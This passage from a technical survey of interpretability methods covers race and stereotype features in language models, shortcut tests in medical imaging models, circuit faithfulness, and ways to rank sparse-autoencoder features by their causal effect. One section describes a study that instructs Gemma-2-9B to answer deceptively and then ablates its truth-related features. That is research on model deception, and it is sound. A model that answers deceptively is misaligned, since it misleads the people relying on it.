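| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The more realistic tasks were to judge from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or to decide whether a patient should get pain medication. Each case had a Black and a white version. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" shifted with race in all five combinations of task and model, though in one of them the smaller model was more likely to favor pain medication for Black patients.

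This time, the researchers set all the race-related features they could find to zero (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger). This changed the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by less than 3%. The difference between Black and white patients stayed the same in three of the five combinations and shrank slightly in the other two. Removing features in five layers at once was no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four combinations and overcorrected in the fifth.

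Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features on simple tasks but mixed up with clinical concepts on realistic ones. If so, removing race completely would also remove medical information. A simpler explanation may be that the simple task asks the model to write the patient's race, and removing a feature for "African-American" makes the model less likely to write those words. In the realistic tasks, the prompt already states the race and the answer is only "yes" or "no", so removing a feature that mainly promotes words for race has less effect. If this is right, success on the simple task is weak evidence that the feature drives medical decisions.

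### Why one search found a feature and the other didn't

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that their search may have failed because race is spread over many features or because their dictionaries, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. Ahsan and Wallace succeeded with dictionaries of the same size, although on smaller models, so dictionary size alone is not a convincing explanation.

The two searches also looked for different things. Discharge summaries of Black and white patients differ in the illnesses and social history they describe, and some mention race explicitly. A feature that responds to any of these can help predict race. The mortgage pairs differ only in a name, which makes them a cleaner test of whether race matters but gives a feature much less to respond to.

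A name may also activate different parts of the model from an explicit mention of race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared clinical sentences that state a patient's race with ones that only hint at it through a language or country. In three open models, they looked for neurons that write race-related information into the residual stream. Explicit mentions led them to neurons for words such as "African" and "Asian", while hints led them to neurons for places, such as Haiti for Black patients and Russia for white ones. The two sets overlapped only partially. They did not test names, but names are hints too, so a feature for "African-American" may play little part in how a model processes a name.

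The difference may also have been too small for the SAEs to capture. The average effect of the name was about 1% of the size of the activations. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a difference that small could be lost in the reconstruction error.

Finally, Tripathy and Buckmann judged the top features by their meaning rather than their effects. As in the hospital example, a feature's label may be wrong for the text at hand. A better test would rebuild the steering vector from the top-ranked features and check whether the rebuilt vector still changes decisions. If it did, the dictionary would contain the relevant information under other labels. To find out whether the type of cue matters, researchers could run both searches on the same model, using mortgage applications that state race in one version and only imply it in another.

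Results can also depend on which set of SAEs researchers use. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) removed features linked to stereotypes one at a time and measured the change in a bias score. They used the same procedure to choose features from two sets of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The average change was −0.055 with one set and +0.0002 with the other. An auditor with only the second set might have concluded that such features don't matter.

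They also tested whether each feature had a similar effect across stereotypes about, for example, age, disability and gender. By their criterion, none of the roughly 2,500 features they tested had a consistent effect across these categories. So a feature that affects how a model treats older people may have a quite different effect, or none, on how it treats disabled people.

### Shortcut or overlap

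Even a feature that clearly tracks a group may not affect the output. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that a simple classifier detected stereotype-related information best in the middle layers of three models, but their estimate of that information's influence on the answer peaked at the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth later. A late peak in influence is partly unavoidable because information has to reach the last layer to affect the answer, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a model uses the information a classifier can detect.

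When group information does affect predictions, the next question is whether it should. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied this in six vision models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. For each disease, Sharma trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, then removed the directions for sex and age and trained the classifier again. With $d_s$ and $d_a$ as these directions, at right angles and each of length one, an activation $x$ becomes

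$$\tilde x = x - (x \cdot d_s)\,d_s - (x \cdot d_a)\,d_a.$$

The AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.008 to 0.090. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

Such a drop has two possible reasons. The classifier may be using age as a *shortcut*, marking older patients as ill because illness is more common among them in this dataset. A healthy older patient would then be more likely to get a false alarm. Or the effects of disease and ageing may *overlap*, changing the image in the same way. Glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, for example, so removing the age direction could remove real signs of glaucoma.

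To tell them apart, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Among these pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease, so removing them should do no harm if they were only a shortcut. If there is an overlap, removing them should still reduce accuracy. Removing any two directions can reduce accuracy a little, so Sharma subtracted the average drop from removing directions computed after randomly reassigning age and sex between patients:

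$$E = \text{drop}_{\text{real}} - \overline{\text{drop}}_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

In an early layer of one X-ray model, the drop after matching on age was 0.023, but shuffled ages and sexes gave a drop of 0.024. Without this correction, the first drop would have looked like an overlap.

Matching on age alone left an excess drop of up to 0.008 in some combinations, for glaucoma in one retinal dataset and for enlarged hearts on X-rays. When Sharma also matched on sex, every excess was within 0.001 of zero. A second retinal dataset had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, but matching on age alone removed its drop of up to 0.090. Sharma concludes that every drop is best explained as a shortcut.

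The test could have missed a modest overlap. When Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting the activations of patients with glaucoma along the age direction, accuracy on all patients fell by 0.125, but the excess after matching was only 0.007. The classifier had recovered most of the lost information from related directions. In another check, an artificial age shortcut produced a false excess of up to 0.005 in three of six runs with one model, so Sharma treats any excess below 0.005 as undetectable.

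The study also shows why comparing features between groups isn't enough. Sharma trained SAEs on the three retinal models and listed the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma and the 20 that best predicted an age of 60 or over. The two lists shared seven, six and two features in the three models, compared with at most 0.3 expected by chance. Despite these shared features, the matched test found no overlap between glaucoma and age. Similarly, gestational hypertension is more common among Black patients, so the activity of Ahsan and Wallace's feature alone can't show whether the model is using a medical pattern or a stereotype.

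### Circuits and their faithfulness

So far, people have defined the groups, such as Black and white patients or older and younger ones. But the model may process members of one such group in different ways, as the toy lender does with employed and self-employed women. An analyst could instead group cases by the mechanism the model uses for them.

Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a *circuit*. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs or, in some studies, internal features, and whose edges carry information between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph thought to be enough to perform a task. To test it, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt with a different answer, then check whether the model still favors the original prompt's answer.

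Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure this with the *faithfulness* score

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 5 in the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the score is (3.8 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if $m$ is higher for the circuit than for the full model, and fall below 0 if $m$ is lower for the circuit than for the model with everything replaced.

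To find a circuit, researchers give every edge an attribution on each example, average the attributions over the dataset, and keep the top edges. Averaging assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai and colleagues, keeping the top 5% of edges, tested what happens when it doesn't. Half the prompts in their dataset were additions such as "10 + 50 =", and half tested entity binding, or keeping track of what belongs with what. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to say what box D contains. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

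| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to handle them differently. The circuit from the mixed data does well on both, but it is largely a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% are in both circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores might think they had found one mechanism for the whole dataset. Similarly, a circuit for the toy lender containing both its rules would score a perfect 1 on all applicants, but it wouldn't show that each applicant's score depends on only one rule.

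Mixing doesn't always have this effect. With a cruder attribution method, the mixed circuit for these two tasks scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. The cruder method matched the pattern in the table for seven of the nine task pairs that Rai and colleagues tried. Directly ablating every edge, which was practical for only one pair of tasks on GPT-2, also gave that pattern.

### Different mechanisms within one task

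Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the type of name but not the task itself. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the other variant's circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the random variation they estimated for the test prompts. The table shows the combined results for three models.

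| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object ("John gave a drink to") | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated list | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but a one-way failure is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus additional components. With eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80.

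The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, though some of the failures are small. For example, Qwen's circuit for the eighth box counts as failing on the fourth because it scored 0.92 there, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. The estimate of random variation covers only the choice of test prompts. A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it, so even two circuits for the same variant might sometimes fail to transfer.

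Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's data scored 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Only the last figure is clearly lower than the 0.58 for a single variant.

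### Grouping cases by mechanism

Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Their method is like clustering the toy lender's applicants by the importance of their inputs, except that it groups examples by the importance of the model's connections.

For each example, the method calculates an attribution for every edge and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. This gives a list of up to about a million ones and zeros, which the method compresses to 20 numbers. K-means then groups examples with similar numbers, and the usual procedure finds a circuit for each group. The grouping step does not use task or variant labels.

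On GPT-2, the method divided a mixture of two tasks into seven groups, each containing examples from only one task. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task and scored near zero on almost all examples of the other. When the researchers divided the same data at random, every group's circuit worked on both tasks, which is consistent with the earlier results for mixed data.

Within a task, the method was useful only in the clearest cases. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, 87–100% of examples landed in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed the pattern in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find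 more structure than random groups.

Rai and colleagues treat the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms. The grouping relies on attributions, which are estimates that may be wrong. Prompts with different wording or length could also produce different attributions even if the model handles them in essentially the same way. Within tasks, the researchers had to tell the algorithm how many groups to find because the automatic choice produced too many, and an auditor with real loan applications wouldn't know that number.

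A group also needs a description before anyone can use it in an explanation. If the members of one group all seem to be self-employed applicants with irregular income, the auditor could write new applications that fit this description and similar ones that don't, then test the group's circuit on both sets. If the circuit is faithful only on the first set, the description probably captures a real difference in how the model works. If it is equally faithful on both, the group may be an accident of the clustering, or the auditor may have misunderstood what its members share.

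## Ranking internal features by their effect across a dataset

To learn what drives a lending model's decisions across all its applications, an auditor can rank the model's internal features by how far each one moves the output. Ranking them by how closely their activity correlates with the output is quick, but it can put a feature with almost no effect at the top, as the "Turkish" example showed.

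### Computing the ranking

The analyst first has to choose an output, an intervention and a set of prompts, because the ranking can change with any of them. For the lending model, the output could be the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "deny". The intervention matters if, for example, a feature has an activity of about 5 on every application. Setting it to zero (zero-ablation) might change the output a lot, while setting it to its mean (mean-ablation) would change almost nothing. Zero-ablation tests whether the model depends on the feature at all, and mean-ablation tests whether differences in the feature's activity matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses resample ablation, which replaces the feature's activity with values drawn from its own distribution, either at every token or only where the feature is active.

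Ablating every feature on every prompt is exact but slow. With 16,000 features and 1,000 prompts, it could take 16 million runs. The gradient gives an estimate for all the features from one backward pass per prompt. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation on prompt $x$, the estimated effect of setting feature $j$ to zero is

$$\hat e_j(x) = -f_j(x)\; d_j^\top g(x).$$

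For example, if the feature's activity is 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activity, removing the feature should lower the output by 0.6. If the feature is active at several tokens, the analyst adds up the estimates for each token.

The analyst then averages the estimates over the prompts, ranks the features by the size of the average, and ablates the top ones on new prompts to measure their actual effects. New prompts are needed because, among thousands of features, some will rank near the top by chance.

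### How often and how strongly

Zero-ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a feature's average effect is the share of prompts on which it is active multiplied by its average effect on those prompts. A feature that is active on 1% of prompts with an effect of 2 has an average of 0.02. So does a feature that is active on every prompt with an effect of 0.02. The rare feature might decide the outcome for a few applicants, while the common one probably decides it for nobody. A global explanation should therefore report both numbers. (Reading a feature's likely effects from the weights needs no prompts, but it can't show how often the feature is active.)

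Rare features are also hard to measure. A feature active on 1% of prompts has a 13% chance of not appearing at all in a sample of 200, and its average effect will usually be based on two or three cases. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel in the average, as they did for the toy lender's inputs, so it helps to report the average absolute effect too.

### Why correlation doesn't determine the effect

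Suppose features A and B always have the same activity, and the output equals B's activity. A correlates perfectly with the output, but removing A does not change the output. If the output equalled A's activity instead, all the recorded activities and outputs would be the same, but removing A would change the output. Nobody could use those records to tell the two models apart, however many prompts they covered.

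Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their target, which they call the *intervention attribution*, is the average of the edit times the output's gradient:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $F$ is the output as a function of it, and $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the intervention makes. For zero-ablation, this is the average of the estimates above. Correlations, differences between class averages and probe coefficients depend only on the activations and outputs that occur in the data. If the average edit points in a direction in which the observed activations don't vary, two models can match on every observed prompt and still have any two values of $\alpha$. These scores then can't even determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

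In the experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly expected, because the experiments compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the activations for eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. The theorem also has to allow for many possible models, whereas an analyst with the weights can compute the gradient of the actual model.

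To compare the two kinds of evidence, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score (how far the activation points in the feature's direction) and multiply its slope by the size of the edit. The gap between this prediction and $\alpha$ has three sources:

- **Curvature.** A line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the one the model has at each prompt. If a feature's activity is always 0 or 1 and the output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between, the line has a slope of 1 but the gradient is zero at both ends. (They call this term the Stein residual.)
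- **Omitted variables.** The feature's score may rise and fall with other things that the edit leaves alone, as A did with B. The edit may also change tokens that the line doesn't take into account.
- **Edits that vary with sensitivity.** Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 on half the prompts, and the output responds to it, with a slope of 1, only on those prompts. The average effect of removing it is −1, but multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average slope (0.5) gives −0.5.

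When the two predictions differ, only real interventions can show which is more accurate in practice. In the curvature example, removing the feature where it is active lowers the output by 1, as the line predicts, while the gradient predicts no change.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran those interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the right answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects. They estimated slopes only among prompts with the same answer and length, because otherwise a feature's slope would mostly have reflected differences between answers, such as Paris and Rome.

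The gradient predicted the effect of very small steering edits almost perfectly, as expected. The fitted lines typically overstated this effect by a factor of more than 100 for the features with the largest coefficients.

Zero-ablation is a harder test because the edits are larger. The gradient got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases and the fitted line in 17–35%. The second figure makes correlation look worse than it is, partly because the line used only the feature's score at the last token. It therefore predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Many coefficients were also noisy. Among features whose coefficient and gradient estimate were both clearly different from zero, the two had opposite signs in 49 of 221 cases (22%). This comparison used steering at the last token, so it avoids the problem of inactive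 features. Correlation therefore seems to be a fair guide to the direction of an effect when there is enough data, but a very poor guide to its size.

They also used six rules to choose sets of up to ten features, then removed each set on held-out prompts. The table averages over 28 combinations of model and task. Effects are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and I calculated the averages from the differences they report.

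| Rule for choosing the features | Average effect of removing the set | Combinations where the gradient's set had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI (an importance test designed for correlated variables) | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

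The gradient rule has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it picks features whose estimated effects are in the same direction. The other rules ignore direction, so the effects of their features can cancel. The gradient rule's lead over FDFI could also be due to chance, and FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. The results for correlation and probe coefficients seem too lopsided for either explanation to be enough.

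The "Turkish" example comes from this comparison. The researchers chose it after seeing the combined results. Their rule allowed only tasks where the gradient's set had done better, and only one task qualified. On two other prompts from that task, removing the same feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. These changes are much smaller than the one for "Turkish", and neither changed the model's top answer.

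### A steep slope isn't enough

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, seem at first to contradict these results. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively whether statements were true or false. They then ranked its SAE features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with a linear probe for truth and by how steeply the output responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing 16 features changed the model's answer this often:

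| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Best match to the probe, taking activity into account | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Ranking by gradient was no better than ranking by the probe. But Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient alone, whereas Guo and colleagues multiply it by the size of the edit. Removing a feature that has a large gradient but is rarely active can't do much. The most effective set of features was chosen by alignment with the probe combined with activity, without gradients of the output. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so in this case the model does use that direction. The study did not test gradient times activity, which would have been the most useful comparison.

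### Large edits

A gradient describes only small changes, so its predictions get worse as edits grow. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activity, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 4–24% of the features that FDFI had selected, depending on the model. At five times that amount, the figure was 65–74%. In a slightly different set of 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient correctly identified the FDFI-selected feature with the strongest response in all 28 for small edits, in 16 at the highest observed activity, and in 5 at five times that level. Random choice would average 3.3. For steering at that strength, effects measured at the same strength are a better basis for ranking features.

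Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to find unreliable estimates without running every ablation. For an edit $\delta$, the gradient's error is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ records how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of attention heads and neurons. These included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

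Adding the correction term to the estimate removes some of the error. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, using a task about who receives an object, a version that applies the correction in five steps cut the average error for the five most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Most of these tests used heads and neurons, and SAE features could behave differently.

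Such errors don't cancel over a large dataset if they recur in the same direction. If an estimate is 0.3 too high on every prompt, the average is also 0.3 too high. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors tend to recur in this way. They measure the exact effects on a few prompts, work out each component's average error, and correct its estimates on all the other prompts by that amount. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75–79%. Averaging only the few exact measurements was 6 to 15 times less accurate, because effects vary more between prompts than errors do.

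### Features that cover for each other

Real ablations can mislead as well. Suppose the output is the larger of two features' activities, with A at 5 and B at 4.

| Removed | Gradient estimate | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −5 | −5 |

If feature B can take over from feature A, removing A has little effect, and B looks irrelevant as long as A is present. Language models often behave this way, which researchers call *self-repair*. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair makes ablation underestimate a component's importance. A single ablation also can't show whether a backup switches on only when the main component fails or responds in proportion to any change. Reducing a feature's activity in several steps would help distinguish these cases.

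*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find the backups. It removes the main circuit, then measures the other components again. The backups are the components that looked weak before but matter now. The same approach should work for ranking features, by removing the top few and ranking the rest again. In the example, B's effect would change from 0 to −4.

Effects may also fail to add up because features push in different directions or interact. On Guo and colleagues' prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradient estimates predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely. The estimates for the single features that were checked were close. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the features that ranked highly on both lists, the share of changed answers rose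 to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features removed pushed the other way. Testing a claim about a group of features therefore requires ablating the whole group.

### Effects outside the dictionary or the dataset

A ranking can include only the features in the dictionary. The SAEs that Guo and colleagues used did not explain between 4.5% (Gemma-2-9B) and 27.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the variance in the activations, and their ablations left this remainder in place. Even a small remainder could matter, as with the applicants' names in the mortgage experiment. Analysts can score the remainder with the same formula, multiplying it by the gradient, and rank it alongside the features. If it ranks near the top, the dictionary is missing something important.

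The ranking also depends on the prompts used to produce it, as the toy lender's importance scores depended on its mix of applicants. In *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), for example, Gemma-2-2B scored 14% on a hard multiple-choice test. Steering with features chosen on an easier test of the same kind raised the score to 20%, but steering with features chosen on ambiguous questions about social groups lowered it to 11%.

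### When correlation is the right tool

Some questions are about the data rather than the model. The news headline study that Peng and colleagues describe was meant to find out what readers respond to. Ablating a feature would have changed the language model's output but revealed nothing about readers. A detector doesn't need causal features either. A feature that is reliably active on prompts about weapons can flag them even if removing it wouldn't change the model's answers.

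Correlation can also suggest features to steer with, though what activates a feature may differ from what it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature strongly active on words like "primary". Steering with it didn't produce text about that concept, and at high strength the model just repeated "school".

Larger sets of features have done better. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Llama-2-7B to write with a chosen sentiment. Choosing the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples raised the success rate from 38% to 60%. They argue that such rankings are still not the best choice, partly because feature splitting can leave useful features with low scores. Adding features with directions similar to those of the top ones raised the rate to 63%, so most of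 the gain came from the original ranking.

Cho and colleagues rank features by how well their activity correlates with correct answers, then test whether steering with them helps. Steering Gemma-2-2B with the top feature from each layer raised its refusals of harmful requests from 47% to 74%. The same method lowered its average score on school maths problems from 54% to 40%, with very large differences between runs. When they kept only the features that had improved results in a separate test, the maths score was 53%, about the same as without steering.

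## Reading general mechanisms from the links between features

A ranking shows which internal features matter across a dataset, but not how they work together. Suppose features for "self-employed" and "irregular income" both rank highly in a lending model. The ranking can't show whether one activates the other or whether each affects the decision separately. An attribution graph shows such links, but only for one prompt. To find links that hold more generally, researchers can combine many graphs or read the links from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

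### Pooling attribution graphs

The simplest way to combine graphs is to build one for each prompt and count how often each feature appears. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) counts features this way in graphs of linear probes for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs varied at the periphery but shared a core of features. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6–21 times as often as a random feature.

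Part of that gap is inherent, because a feature that appears in only two graphs out of 100 can hardly predict scores across all the prompts, so the best predictors will usually be common features. A shared feature may also reflect something else that the prompts have in common. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects film reviews. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall, but it responds to pairs of options such as "formal or casual". To rule out such features, the contrasting prompts need to match the originals in style and subject.

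The core also depends on what the graphs explain. Removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graphs cut the probe's average score from 103 to 41 but didn't change any of the model's next tokens. Those graphs explain how toxicity becomes detectable inside the model rather than what the model writes.

Feature splitting causes the opposite problem by hiding what prompts share. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Merging similar features before counting would help. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) released a tool that pools a feature's scores over rephrasings of one fact, but they did not evaluate it.

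### Virtual weights and interference

Pooled graphs can only show links that the chosen prompts happen to use, while the weights contain every link. Each link has a virtual weight, which appeared in the formula for a graph's edges as the amount that one unit of the source's activity adds to the target's input. Without attention and rescaling, this weight is the same for every prompt:

$$V_{st} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot e_t.$$

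A full table of virtual weights would include many links that the model never uses. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest links to features with no clear connection to games. The researchers also checked the links of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

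These links arise from superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study a small network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. Ideally, each feature would be linked only to itself. But in some settings, training arranges five features as a pentagon in a plane, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length one, a feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two.

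A bias of −0.31 hides the problem as long as only one feature is active. With feature 1 at full strength, its output is 0.69 and all the others are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, both their outputs are zero and feature 2, which lies between them, has an output of 0.31. Such errors add little to the network's loss if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together.

Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. When Olah and colleagues trained a toy model twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were similar in both runs, but the interference weights differed. In a more complex toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

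Interference weights still affect what the model computes, and some researchers suspect they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Someone studying such attacks would want to keep these weights in the diagram. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore them, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny. They also say avoiding interference was their main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

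### Weighting links by joint activity

One way to filter out interference is to check how active the two features are on the same tokens. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activity, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_s\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\big].$$

The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is more active:

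$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and the dataset has four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source activity | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Target activity | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For ERA, the source's average is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, so the score is 0.5. For TWERA, the average product is (2 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 2 and the target's average activity is 1, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If two features are never active on the same token, both scores are zero, even with a virtual weight of 5.

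The two scores differ more when features are rare. If we add 196 tokens on which neither feature is active, ERA falls to 0.01 but TWERA stays at 1.0. ERA measures a link's contribution over the whole dataset, while TWERA measures it when the target is active.

When the Anthropic researchers ranked the game feature's links by TWERA, sensible links, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top and many unrelated ones dropped out. But some extremely small virtual weights also scored high because the features they joined were so often active together. In their toy model, Olah and colleagues compared several scores that take little compute, including expected attribution and a target-weighted version, with the effect of removing each link. The scores looked much more promising for finding the most important links than for finding every useful one.

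Both formulas miss inhibition when one feature always switches another off, because the two are never active together and their link scores zero, however important it is. Haiku's features for familiar people, which suppress its "can't answer" features, could have links of this kind. The formulas also leave out everything that passes through attention.

### Two-digit addition

Restricting the domain also reduces interference, because it removes most of the features. Anthropic researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for one of the numbers, such as a number ending in 6, feed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features feed features for the sum,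 such as one for totals ending in 5, which also receives input from the lookup feature for numbers ending in 7 and 8. The graph for "36+59=" is one case of this pattern.

The arithmetic of a single feature explains why the model needs the lookup step. A feature that reads both numbers directly adds a contribution $g(a)$ from one and $h(b)$ from the other, and is active if the total passes a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

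$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can recognise sums in general in one step.

Addition is an unusually favourable case because there are only 10,000 prompts, so the researchers could chart each feature's activity on all of them. When they had labelled features from example texts alone, they had thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was about totals ending in 5. Researchers can't chart a feature for harmful requests this way, because they can't list every possible request. The addition result is also a subgroup explanation, since it covers one kind of sum in one format and the same features may do other things elsewhere.

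### Measuring the links of a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer small enough to test links by removing them. It has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They approximated its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back as a correction. They then wrote out the links between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including those through each of the four attention heads, as about 331 million virtual weights.

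Interference is hard to avoid because training can't adjust one link without changing others. With 5,120 tokens and positions as inputs and 4,096 possible output tokens, the model has about 21 million direct links from input to output. They all pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so about 2.4 million numbers determine all 21 million links.

Turner and colleagues measure two things about each link. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. For a link with virtual weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to output token $j$, this is

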